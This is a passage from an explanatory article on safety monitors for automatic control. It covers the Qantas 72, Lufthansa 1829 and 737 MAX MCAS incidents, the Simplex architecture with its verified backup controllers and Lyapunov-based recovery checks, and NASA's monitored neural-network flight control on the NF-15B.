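This filter handled a single short spike, which was over before step 4. It also handled a lasting error, because step 1 removed the source after one second. It failed when one short spike started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when the wait ended.

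About two minutes before the first dive, unit 1 had begun to send spikes on all its measurements. The true angle of attack was about 2.3°, and the spikes showed 50.6°. At the end of a waiting period, the computers therefore accepted an average of

(50.6° + 2.3°) / 2 ≈ 26°,

far beyond any stall. The angle-of-attack protection commanded 4° of nose-down elevator. A second function, which counters a tendency of the nose to rise at high speed, added 6°. The captain pulled back immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds his stick had no influence on the aircraft's pitch.

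The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and nearly everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The two dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. The crew landed at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first dive.

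The other two air data units worked normally throughout the flight, so the aircraft had enough correct information to avoid the accident. After the first dive, the computer in charge gave up control of the elevators because its two internal channels, which read the data at slightly different moments, disagreed. Another computer took over, but it applied the same algorithm to the same data and pitched the aircraft down again less than three minutes after the first dive. Separate teams had written the software for the two channels, but both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the mistake. The second dive was milder because the computers changed to alternate law during it, which removed the protection's 4° and left only the other function's 6°.

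Airbus had introduced the gap while fixing a different fault. The A330's algorithm was originally the one certified for the A320. During a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second wait. Reviews, simulations and tests of the new version did not reveal how two spikes with particular timing would affect it.

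Airbus's safety analysts had identified the resulting danger, a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract. The company's target was less than one such event in a billion flight hours. The analysts found only one way it could happen, with two air data units giving false angles at the same time, and calculated that this was rare enough. The accident had a different cause, which their calculation did not include. The A330 and A340 fleets had one event in 28 million flight hours, about 36 times the target rate. A single event is weak evidence of a rate, and the ATSB found the frequency acceptable under the certification rules for a failure of this severity.

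Other parts of the design limited the damage. Below 500 feet, the angle-of-attack protection waits two seconds before acting, longer than any spike that could get through the filter. The second function works only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear retracted. When Airbus simulated a false activation just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. The ATSB therefore considered a worse outcome very unlikely.

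### Lufthansa flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao in rain. Eight minutes after take-off, at about 19,500 feet and −35 °C, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position. The false data on the Qantas flight had come in spikes, but these sensors gave a steady false value, which Airbus's analysis for the BFU put at 4.5°.

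This was harmless at first, but AlphaProt fell below 4.5° as the aircraft climbed and its Mach number rose. The pilots saw the band on their speed display that marks the protection's threshold rising unusually fast. The protection activates at AlphaProt when the autopilot is off, but only at 1° above it when the autopilot is on. The co-pilot, suspecting a problem, disconnected the autopilot just below 31,000 feet, when AlphaProt was 4.2°, and the computers began to lower the nose.

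Normally, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle, and the command ends when the angle falls to AlphaProt. Because the vanes were frozen, the measured angle stayed at 4.5° however far the nose dropped. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, yet the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The third sensor was correct, but its reading now differed so much from those of the frozen pair that the computers rejected it.

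The commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. Full back stick demands AlphaMax, which was still above the frozen value, so the computers raised the nose. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, but the commander had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back to keep it level. Airbus later warned that with blocked sensors even full back stick might not stop the nose from dropping. AlphaMax also falls below the frozen value at a high enough Mach number, which the aircraft can reach as it speeds up in a dive.

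The crew found no suitable procedure in their emergency handbook, and resetting two computers had no effect. A maintenance message pointed to sensor 3, the one that worked. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off its air data unit, and the crew did so, but nothing changed. The technicians then studied the angles the aircraft had automatically transmitted and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. At 08:59, 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off air data unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they had only one source left and changed to alternate law. The protection stopped, the commander no longer had to pull, and the autopilot worked again. The crew flew on to their destination and used the time to prepare for landing with fewer protections.

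Frozen sensors can also cause the protection to miss a real stall. In November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan during check flights at the end of a lease, killing all seven people on board. Sensors 1 and 2 had stopped at almost identical values while the aircraft was cruising, according to the French investigators' account quoted by Code7700. The crew later slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check its low-speed behaviour, unaware, as the Flight Safety Foundation reports, that ice had blocked the sensors. A vane stuck at a cruising angle can't register an approaching stall. The aircraft stalled, and the crew lost control. The same frozen value may cause a nuisance activation at high speed, when AlphaProt is low, and a missed detection at low speed, when AlphaProt is high.

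### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

False angle-of-attack data also contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In each case, a single faulty sensor repeatedly triggered a function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

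Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX because its engines, which are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, made the control column feel too light at high angles of attack. When the measured angle was high, the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off, MCAS trimmed the whole tailplane nose-down. Unlike the A320's envelope limiter, it did not hold the aircraft at a maximum angle or prevent a pilot from stalling it. The 737's pilots still move the elevators through cables and hydraulics, and no computer caps how far they can pull.

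It was also more dangerous when its data were false, for several reasons.

- **Sensors:** The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On the Lion Air aircraft that sensor read about 21° too high.
- **Duration:** On Qantas 72 the elevators were free to return as soon as the false value faded. A trimmed tailplane stays where it is until somebody moves it back.
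- **Repetition:** One activation could move the tailplane by up to 2.5°. If the pilots trimmed against it and the measured angle was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after they stopped, so the total movement could far exceed 2.5°.
- **Override:** On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stops automatic nose-down trim. It did not stop MCAS.

Pilots could cut electric power to the trim with two switches. A Lion Air crew had done so and landed safely the day before the same aircraft crashed. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crews on both flights had to diagnose a function they had never heard of. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but at their high speed the air loads on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn, and when electric power returned, MCAS lowered the nose again.

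MCAS was officially only a handling aid, yet it proved more difficult to overcome than the hard limits on Airbus aircraft. The danger a safety cage poses to its own machine depends on how far, how long and how often it can move the controls, regardless of how its designers classify it.

### Repairs to the protections

After the Qantas accident, Airbus gave crews a procedure for dealing with the faulty unit and redesigned the algorithm to handle repeated spikes. The manufacturer of the air data unit changed its self-tests, which had not been designed to detect such spikes. Investigators never established what triggered the spikes, but the unit's processor probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another.

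Regulators had known about blocked sensors before the Lufthansa flight. In an emergency directive for the A320 family, the US Department of Transportation described an aircraft on which all the angle-of-attack sensors jammed during a climb and the protection then activated as the Mach number rose. The aircraft's sensors sat on cone-shaped mounting plates, and a 2013 directive required airlines to replace such plates on the A320 family with flat ones. On 8 December 2014, after the Lufthansa flight, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if the protection activated wrongly. The European regulator made the procedure mandatory the next day. A later US Department of Transportation rule required airlines to replace certain sensors and to inspect and heat-test others.

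The emergency procedure gave pilots a documented way to bypass Airbus's hard limits. It is crude because it removes several protections at once and works only if the crew recognises the fault in time.

Regulators worldwide grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. Before the US regulator cleared it to fly again in November 2020, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and stay inactive if they disagree. MCAS now activates only once per high-angle event and can't move the tailplane further than pilots can counteract with the column. Pilots must also complete simulator training for an MCAS failure.

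### Does envelope protection prevent accidents?

The main statistical evidence comes from a manufacturer, Airbus, whose *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations. The fourth generation, which has fly-by-wire and envelope protection, has a 91% lower rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight than the third. In the ten years to 2025, the fourth generation had no such accidents, while the third had 0.06 per million flights. Fourth-generation aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone. Even if they made only 100 million over the decade, the third generation's rate would have produced about six accidents, and the probability of none would be e⁻⁶, or about one in 400, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

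But envelope protection is only one possible explanation. Airbus also credits better training, regulation and safety culture for the general fall in accidents. Its last ten-year average for the second generation was 0.34 loss-of-control accidents per million flights, so the rate fell by more than 80% between two generations that both lacked envelope protection. The figures also can't settle the dispute between hard and soft limits, because the fourth generation includes the Boeing 777 and 787 as well as the Airbus types.

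The definitions also make the protection look more effective. Airbus does not count an accident as loss of control if its main cause was a system failure, so accidents caused by faulty protection might not be counted. It excludes test and acceptance flights too, and therefore the Perpignan accident.

Individual flights provide more direct evidence that the protection acts on real dangers. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* describes an Air France A321 that lost speed while approaching Paris on 20 July 2012 without its crew noticing. The protection activated, and the aircraft was not damaged. Nobody can tell whether the crew would have noticed in time without it. Flights like this one do not appear in accident statistics, so the number of accidents that envelope protection has prevented is unknown.

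## From 1995: the Simplex architecture

The gap in the A330's software that caused the accident on Qantas flight 72 came from a correction to an older program. Factories risk introducing similar faults whenever they change a control program, so many keep the old one. In the early 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) looked for a safe way to make such changes while the plant was running. Their Simplex architecture lets an unverified new controller control the machine, but switches to a simple, verified one before the new controller's mistakes become irreversible.

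### Upgrading a plant that cannot stop

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had improved a product's yield and quality in a pilot plant. The factory never adopted the improvement, although it needed only minor software changes. The technician who had written the control programs was gone, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production at a cost of thousands of dollars. Another factory bought a better machine and spent several times its price connecting it to the existing equipment.

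Redundant computers do not solve this problem. Suppose three computers run the same control program and vote on each command. If engineers upgrade one of them, the other two outvote it, so the plant gains nothing even if the new program is better. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, those two outvote the third and the plant follows the faulty command. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

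The Simplex architecture drops the requirement that the computers agree. Two controllers are "analytically redundant" if both meet the same requirements, even when their outputs differ. Baby formula is analytically redundant to mother's milk because both meet an infant's basic nutritional needs. In a plant, the shared requirement is to stay out of states that cause damage or injury. The new controller may also be faster or more accurate, but the backup does not have to match it.

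An upgrade under Simplex then goes through four stages.

1. The system starts the new program alongside the old one.
2. The new program receives live measurements and computes commands, which the system records but does not use.
3. The system waits until those commands settle down.
4. The system turns off the old program's output and turns on the new one's.

The waiting period prevents a jolt at the handover, but a new program can work well for an hour and fail on the second day. The plant therefore needs a safety cage for as long as the new program controls it.

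### One control cycle

*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes how a command passes through Simplex. The following cycle repeats many times a second.

1. Sensors measure the machine, and a program estimates its state from the measurements and from the last command.
2. The primary controller and the backup controller each compute a command from that state.
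3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe if the primary's command took effect.
4. If so, the switch sends the primary's command to the motors. Otherwise it sends the backup's.
5. The system records the chosen command for use in the next estimate.

The backup computes a command in every cycle, although the switch normally discards it. This way, a replacement is ready if the monitor rejects the primary's command or the primary crashes and produces none.

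The third step distinguishes Simplex from an ordinary check on a program's output. Sha explains the difference in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting example. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to verify, while a faster program may be too complicated to verify. A system can run the fast program first and check its answer, which takes only one pass through the list. If the answer is wrong or late, the system uses bubble sort instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

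The blog post *N-version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) notes that bubble sort is not a full specification of the task. A faulty program could pass this check by returning an empty list, for example, which is sorted. Sha's design prevents this by letting the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any.

In control, there is often nothing comparable to check. Suppose a controller balancing a rod on a moving cart pushes the cart left when the backup would have pushed it right. The push may be a mistake or the start of a clever recovery, and the monitor would need to be at least as good a controller to tell which. Sha's central point is that a command is safe to execute if the backup can recover from the state it leads to, even if nobody can judge whether the command is correct. The monitor therefore rejects a command that might lead to instability, and otherwise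 gives it the "benefit of doubt".

The primary controller can then be almost anything. Sha's examples include a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery, and aircraft guidance software certified to a lower level than the autopilot it steers. Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, list neural networks among the technologies suitable for the primary controller. Later designs such as Neural Simplex and Black-Box Simplex took up this idea.

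### The recoverable region

The monitor must be able to check in a fraction of a millisecond whether the backup can recover from the current state. For the vehicle and the wall, it could use the stopping distance. For machines with more complicated motion, Sha's group used a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a quantity that falls as long as the backup is in control, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. Because the quantity can only fall, a machine that starts below a given level stays below it.

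A cart on a short track shows how this works. Let x₁ be its distance from the middle of the track in metres, x₂ its velocity in metres per second, and u the commanded acceleration. A dot stands for a rate of change, so

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u.

The track and the motor set the limits |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 2. The backup controller is u = −x₁ − x₂, which pulls the cart towards the middle and slows it down. As the Lyapunov function, take

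V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Its rate of change is

V̇ = 2.4x₁ẋ₁ + 0.2(ẋ₁x₂ + x₁ẋ₂) + 2.2x₂ẋ₂.

With the backup in control, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂. After substitution the terms in x₁x₂ cancel, which leaves

V̇ = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂².

This is negative except when the cart is at rest in the middle of the track, so V falls in every other state. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse, and the backup keeps the cart inside it. Within the ellipse, the distance is at most 0.92, the speed is at most 0.96, and the backup's command is at most 1.27. These are all within the limits, so the backup can recover from every state in the ellipse, and the monitor only has to calculate V.

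The table compares three states. The last two columns give the farthest point the cart would reach, first with the backup in control and then with the motor braking at full force.

| State (x₁, x₂) | V | Farthest point with the backup | With u = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 1.34 | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

At (0.6, 0.5) the primary controller stays in control. At (0.9, 0.5) the monitor should already have switched to the backup, because V is above 1 and the proof does not cover this state. The state breaks no limit, however, and the backup would still stop the cart two millimetres short of the end of the track. From (0.9, 0.6) the backup would overrun the track, although a backup that braked harder would not. The recoverable region therefore depends on the backup, and it is smaller than the safe set, which contains every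 state from which some controller could keep the cart within its limits.

The switch must also come before V reaches 1, because the primary controller keeps acting until the next check. Inside the ellipse, the primary can raise V by at most about 4.75 per second, by pushing at full force in the direction of travel. If the monitor checks 50 times a second, V could rise by almost 0.1 between checks, so the monitor should switch at V = 0.9. Crenshaw describes the same arrangement for a balanced rod, which has to stay within one envelope, while the primary keeps control only within a tighter one.

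### How engineers find the ellipse

For the cart, a suitable V is easy to find by hand. An aircraft model may have a dozen state variables, and a computer has to search for both V and the backup controller. For a linear model

ẋ = Ax + Bu,

the backup has the form u = Kx and the Lyapunov function is V = xᵀPx, where K and P are tables of unknown numbers. V falls if the matrix (A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) is negative definite, which is the matrix version of "less than zero". This condition multiplies the unknowns P and K together, which makes the search hard. Engineers avoid this by solving for Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ instead, which turns the condition into

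AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0.

No unknowns are now multiplied together, so this is a linear matrix inequality, which standard software solves quickly. A physical limit written as aᵀx ≤ 1 holds throughout the ellipsoid if aᵀQa ≤ 1, which is also linear in Q. The software picks the solution with the largest ellipsoid.

The guarantee holds for the linear model. Real machines are rarely linear, so engineers use an approximation that is accurate near one operating condition. Heidlauf et al. do this for a fighter aircraft in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*. They start from steady flight and treat pitching separately from rolling and turning, since the two hardly affect each other there. The approximation gets worse in a violent manoeuvre, and an ellipsoid based on it may include states from which the real aircraft can't recover. Some chemical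 processes have no precise model, and Foo notes that engineers may then have to find the region by experiment.

### Pendulums, chip making and an F-16

By 1995 the SEI had two demonstrations, both balancing a rod on a moving cart. Without constant correction the rod falls within moments, so a controller fault soon becomes visible. In the first demonstration, which ran on a single personal computer, members of the audience could change the control program while it ran and insert any bug they liked. Sha and colleagues report that such changes could improve the control of the rod but not degrade it. This claim is stronger than a claim of safety, because a poor controller can make the rod sway indefinitely without leaving the recoverable region. A monitor that supports the stronger claim must compare performance with a standard as well as check that the rod stays in that region.

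The second demonstration used three computers. One led while the others monitored it, and if a majority detected that it had broken the rules, they replaced it. Sha and colleagues proved that the replacement takes at most two of the slowest computer's sampling periods after the violation becomes detectable. An attacker with full administrator rights on one of the computers could not degrade control of the rod.

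Sha's group at the University of Illinois later put a pendulum online in a public laboratory called Telelab. Anyone could submit a control program through the web, replace the running program without stopping the pendulum, and watch the result on video. If a bug made the control worse, Telelab detected the change and took over before the rod fell. The test was unusually open because the designers did not choose the faults. But a falling rod posed no danger to people, and the pendulum is among the best-understood machines in control theory.

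Other applications were closer to industry. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) demonstrated Simplex on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard way for chip makers to grow thin films on silicon. For the US Navy, researchers built a model submarine, a capsule that rises and sinks in a five-foot tank as a pump moves air in and out. The model had four redundant control systems, each with a simple controller and a better but occasionally faulty one.

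SEI engineers also used linear matrix inequalities to design a backup controller for the automatic landing of an F-16. The backup had to complete the landing by itself. The study was a design exercise, and neither it nor the laboratory demonstrations produced a service record like those of ELEKTRA or the airliners.

Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example from regular service. Its normal flight control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha thought the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary one can handle, which would make the 777 an instance of the same principle.

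### Sha's reliability model

Simplex gives part of a project's budget to a controller that will rarely be in charge. In his 2001 article, Sha defended this choice with a simple model of how effort buys reliability. If R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, then

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it, and k is a constant. Complexity here means the number of steps needed to verify the program, so an old, fully verified component adds none. The formula expresses the idea that complexity breeds bugs. Because budgets are finite, a team that writes three versions has only a third of the effort for each.

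*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, uses a program that fails once in ten years on average when it receives the whole budget. The probability that it survives one year is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. With a third of the effort, each of three versions fails three times as often and survives the year with probability r = e^(−0.3), or 74.1%. A majority vote needs at least two working versions, which has the probability

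3r² − 2r³ = 83.3%.

Splitting the effort has therefore made the system worse. Had each version received the full budget, the vote would have reached 97.5%.

If half the effort instead goes to a backup with a tenth of the primary controller's complexity, the primary fails during the year with probability 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18.1%, and the backup with probability 1 − e^(−0.02), or 2.0%. If the failures are independent and the switch is perfect, both fail with probability 0.181 × 0.020, or about 0.4%. The machine then stays safe with probability 99.6%, although its more capable controller is less reliable than before.

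| How the team spends the same effort | Probability of surviving one year |
|---|---|
| One version | 90.5% |
| Three versions with a majority vote | 83.3% |
| Primary controller and simple backup | 99.6% |

These results depend on the chosen numbers. Foo concludes from Sha's graphs that a single version beats three "nearly all the time", but under the formula three versions are more reliable once a single version's reliability exceeds about 95.6%. In the example, it does so for any period shorter than about five and a half months. If one version survives with 99% probability, three weaker ones together reach 99.7%. Safety-critical software has to be far more reliable than 95.6%, so in this model three versions suit it better than one. *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* reaches a similar conclusion from evidence on software development, and finds independent versions superior especially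 where failures are costly.

The calculation for three versions assumes that they fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicts. At 99%, the advantage of three versions disappears if about three in ten of each version's failures are common to all three. The calculation for the simple backup also assumes independent failures.

The perfect switch matters even more than the backup's simplicity. If the backup were as complex as the primary, the pair would still survive the year with a probability of 96.7%, well above that of the single version, because the model assumes a monitor that always detects when the primary has failed. If the monitor misses a tenth of those failures, the survival probability with the simple backup falls from 99.6% to 97.9%. The monitor would have to miss about half of them before the single version did equally well.

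The formula is also a guess. It satisfies Sha's assumptions, but so would many others, and it is not evidence that cutting the effort to a third triples the failure rate. The case for Simplex is stronger without the formula, because a proof that the backup keeps the cart inside the ellipse does not depend on k, C or E.

### Faults below the controller

Even a correct backup does nothing if the computer never runs it. Sha lists three things that engineers have to verify:

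- Faults in the unverified software can't corrupt the backup or the monitor.
- Both always run on time.
- Both work correctly despite every fault that the designers have assumed can occur.

The 1995 design kept programs in separate areas of memory and gave the backup a higher priority, so a primary controller stuck in a loop could not use up the backup's computing time. But both measures rely on the operating system to enforce them, and operating systems are large programs that few engineers can verify.

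In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009), Bak, Chivukula and colleagues moved the safety functions into separate hardware, so that safety no longer depended on the operating system or the main processor. Sha had described this approach for a reprogrammable chip, whose circuits can carry out the backup's calculations without an operating system. The primary controller stays on the ordinary computer, and the hardware takes over if that computer freezes. Bak and colleagues deliberately caused controller and operating-system faults on a pendulum, and the system withstood them. They also designed a heart pacemaker this way and compared its guarantees with those of an earlier generation. Their tools generated the hardware description from a checked model of the design, reducing the chance of manual errors.

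Separate hardware adds cost. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) instead proposed restarting the system, which also doesn't rely on a correct operating system. A restart clears many software faults, but a machine that moves unsupervised during the restart needs a larger safety margin.

A deliberate attack is harder to contain than a bug because an attacker may target the monitor as well as the controller. After the Stuxnet worm showed that industrial control systems were open to attack, *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapted the Simplex architecture to improve security.

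None of these designs helps if the machine itself changes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, point out that a physical failure can alter the dynamics the original design depends on. Suppose the cart's motor is damaged and delivers only half the force that the backup requests. At (0.6, 0.5), V now rises at 0.10 per second instead of falling at 0.57. The monitor still correctly calculates that V is below 1, but the proof no longer applies. RSimplex addresses software and physical failures together.

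Faulty sensors can also mislead the monitor, and Crenshaw acknowledges that the early pendulum could not have handled one. Crenshaw applied Simplex to a laboratory camera system that sometimes caused model cars to collide by reporting wrong positions. The system then gave a confidence level with each position, and cars stopped when their positions were too uncertain. In trials, it reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time.

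### Checking recovery during operation

Because its test is simple, the monitor takes control away when the cart is at (0.9, 0.5), a state from which the backup would have recovered. The test tends to exclude a larger share of recoverable states as the number of state variables grows. A ball that just fits into a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 31% in four and 0.25% in ten, and an ellipsoid inside rectangular limits also fills a shrinking share of the space. The ellipsoid also excludes states where the backup would have to use the motor's full force, even those from which it would recover.

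Simulating the backup from every state beforehand and storing the results would take too long for a model with many state variables. *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) calculates the time needed for a model with 11. With 100 values for each variable, there are 10²² combinations, and at a millionth of a second each the simulations would take 317 million years. To finish in one year, engineers could use only about 17 values per variable, or roughly one every 20 degrees for an angle.

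Bak and colleagues instead made the monitor compute the recovery during operation, only from the machine's current state. The state may leave the ellipsoid as long as the backup can bring it back without breaking a limit. Once it is back inside, the old proof applies, so the monitor only has to compute a short time ahead. The cart at (0.9, 0.5) would return to the ellipse after about one second.

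The monitor tracks a box that contains every state the machine might be in, because measurements and calculations contain small errors and a single simulated path would not be a proof. For each side of the box, it calculates how fast the state could move outwards at most and shifts the side accordingly. If the whole box ends up inside the ellipsoid without touching a limit, the backup can recover from every state in the original box. The box grows a little too large at each step, so the monitor repeats the calculation with smaller steps while it has time left. In a close case such as the cart's, where the margin is two millimetres, even a slightly oversized box would make the monitor switch to the backup unnecessarily.

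On a simulated pendulum with four state variables and a motor of limited force, the method enlarged the region available to the primary controller by 227%; the maximum possible was 247%. The journal version, *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016), more cautiously describes the region for the same pendulum as "over twice as large" and adds tests on small embedded processors.

The method gives better answers the longer it runs, but many safety-critical systems need a guaranteed upper limit on how long each calculation takes. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, developed a version with such a limit. The lowest limit they achieved on one microprocessor was 32.861 milliseconds. A monitor on that chip could make about 30 checks a second, and each check would have to allow for anything the primary controller might do before the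 next one.

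## From the late 1990s: neural networks in experimental flight control

Simplex monitors and ordinary flight controllers both rely on a model of the machine. In 1984 the US Air Force lost a B-1A bomber after its wing sweep was changed without the matching transfer of fuel. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* cites the accident as a case in which an aircraft's stability changed more than its control system could tolerate. From the late 1990s, NASA tried to make aircraft survive such changes by adding neural networks that adjust the controls in flight.

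### A controller with unknown parameters

The controllers in these experiments used the same kind of linear model as Simplex,

ẋ = Ax + Bu,

where A describes how the aircraft moves by itself and B describes what its control surfaces do. To produce a desired acceleration ẋ_c, the controller solves the model for the surface positions:

u = B⁻¹(ẋ_c − Ax).

A bent wing changes A, and a jammed control surface changes B. Suppose a jam halves the effect of the pitch controls. The controller calculates surface positions for a pitch acceleration of 10°/s², but the aircraft delivers only 5°/s². If a network adds w times the original command, the aircraft delivers 5(1 + w)°/s², so w = 1 restores the full 10°/s². The network finds w by adjusting it to reduce the difference between the commanded and actual acceleration.

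An engineer approving the aircraft before it flies can't know what w will be in flight. Rushby's *Runtime Certification* (2008) points out that traditional certification requires the finished software, whereas adaptive systems change or create functions while they run. His *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009) says that standards such as DO-178B, which covers airborne software, work well in conservative fields because they draw on long experience. Adaptive flight control had little such experience. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports that research began in the 1950s and declined after an X-15 rocket plane crashed.

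### Fault-tolerant control is not a cage

*A neural network based approach to adaptive fault tolerant flight control* (Polycarpou, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) proposed a flight controller that compensates for faults in the aircraft. Engineers often cite it as an early aerospace safety cage, but the label fits poorly because a safety cage limits what an untrusted controller can do.

Related work by members of the same group shows the difference. Zhang, Parisini and Polycarpou (2004), in *Adaptive fault-tolerant control of nonlinear uncertain systems*, and later Zhang, Polycarpou and Parisini, in *Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Class of Nonlinear MIMO Systems*, describe this sequence:

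1. A baseline controller runs the machine. If a fault occurs, it keeps all signals within finite bounds until the diagnosis program detects the fault.
2. The diagnosis program detects the fault and identifies it. Such programs typically compare the machine with a model of a healthy one, and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds what noise and modelling errors could explain.
3. The controller changes to compensate for the fault, using the diagnosis.

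The researchers analysed stability and tracking mathematically under stated assumptions. But the adaptive controller takes over when the monitor detects a fault in the machine, which is the reverse of Simplex, where the simple controller takes over from the complex one. If the adaptive controller learned a harmful correction, nothing in this sequence would take control away from it. The 2004 flight controller is therefore better classed as a primary controller that would itself need a cage.

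### Twenty-three weights in an F-15

NASA flew an adaptive controller with a safety cage on a heavily modified F-15. In an earlier project on the aircraft, which had its flight readiness reviews in February 1999, a neural network supplied numbers describing the aircraft's stability and response to its controls. A separate algorithm then calculated the control gains, according to Tech Briefs. In early 2006, NASA began testing networks that learned in flight and added their own corrections to the commands.

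Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe three networks, with seven inputs for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. Each network multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights and added up the results. Eighty times a second, each weight W changed at the rate

Ẇ = −G(ZB + L|Z|W),

where Z is the error, B is the input belonging to that weight, G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls the weight back towards zero. A mathematical proof guaranteed that errors and weights would remain bounded, but a bounded error can still be too large for a pilot.

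With only 23 weights, engineers could tell what each one did, but not what values the weights would take in flight.

NASA simulated two kinds of damage. In the first, the flight computers held the left stabilator, half of the horizontal tail, at a fixed angle. A pitch command then produced half the expected effect and rolled the aircraft. In the second, the computers changed how the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable.

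### The limits around the network

The learning software ran on a processor without a duplicate, so a single fault could send a false command. NASA placed the safety monitors in the aircraft's four-channel flight computers, which could disengage the network and return to conventional control laws. The pilot chose one of two envelopes before a test, and leaving it disengaged the network. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, list the limits, among them these:

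| Quantity | Narrow envelope | Wide envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Bank | ±90° | ±180° |
| Roll rate | ±75°/s | ±300°/s |
| Vertical load | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Sideways load | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |
| Speed | Mach 0.55 to 0.95 | Mach 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 ft | 15,000 to 35,000 ft |

These limits did not contain the worst failure the engineers considered, a hardover. In a hardover, a false command rapidly drives a control surface to an extreme and holds it there. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor did not disengage the network because the sideways load stayed within the envelope, although the engineers judged the aircraft's response unacceptable. The pilots had asked that no disengagement disturb level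 flight by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

The monitor was guarding the edge of the constraint set, where intervention comes too late. The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter", which watched the network's command instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It worked as follows:

1. The limiter placed a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the actuators allowed.
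2. The window followed the command slowly. A command that kept moving in one direction reached the edge, and from then on could move only as fast as the window.
3. At the edge, the network stopped learning and a timer started. If the command was still there when the timer ran out, the limiter disengaged the network.

For pitch, the window size was 52°/s² and the timer ran for 0.1 seconds. If the window extended that far on each side, a hardover starting from the window's centre could add only about 52 × 0.1, or 5°/s, to the pitch rate before disengagement. In simulation, the peak was about 2.3 g with the limiter, compared with 10.5 g with the envelope monitor alone. In another simulated hardover, loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit without the limiter and stayed well below 80% with it.

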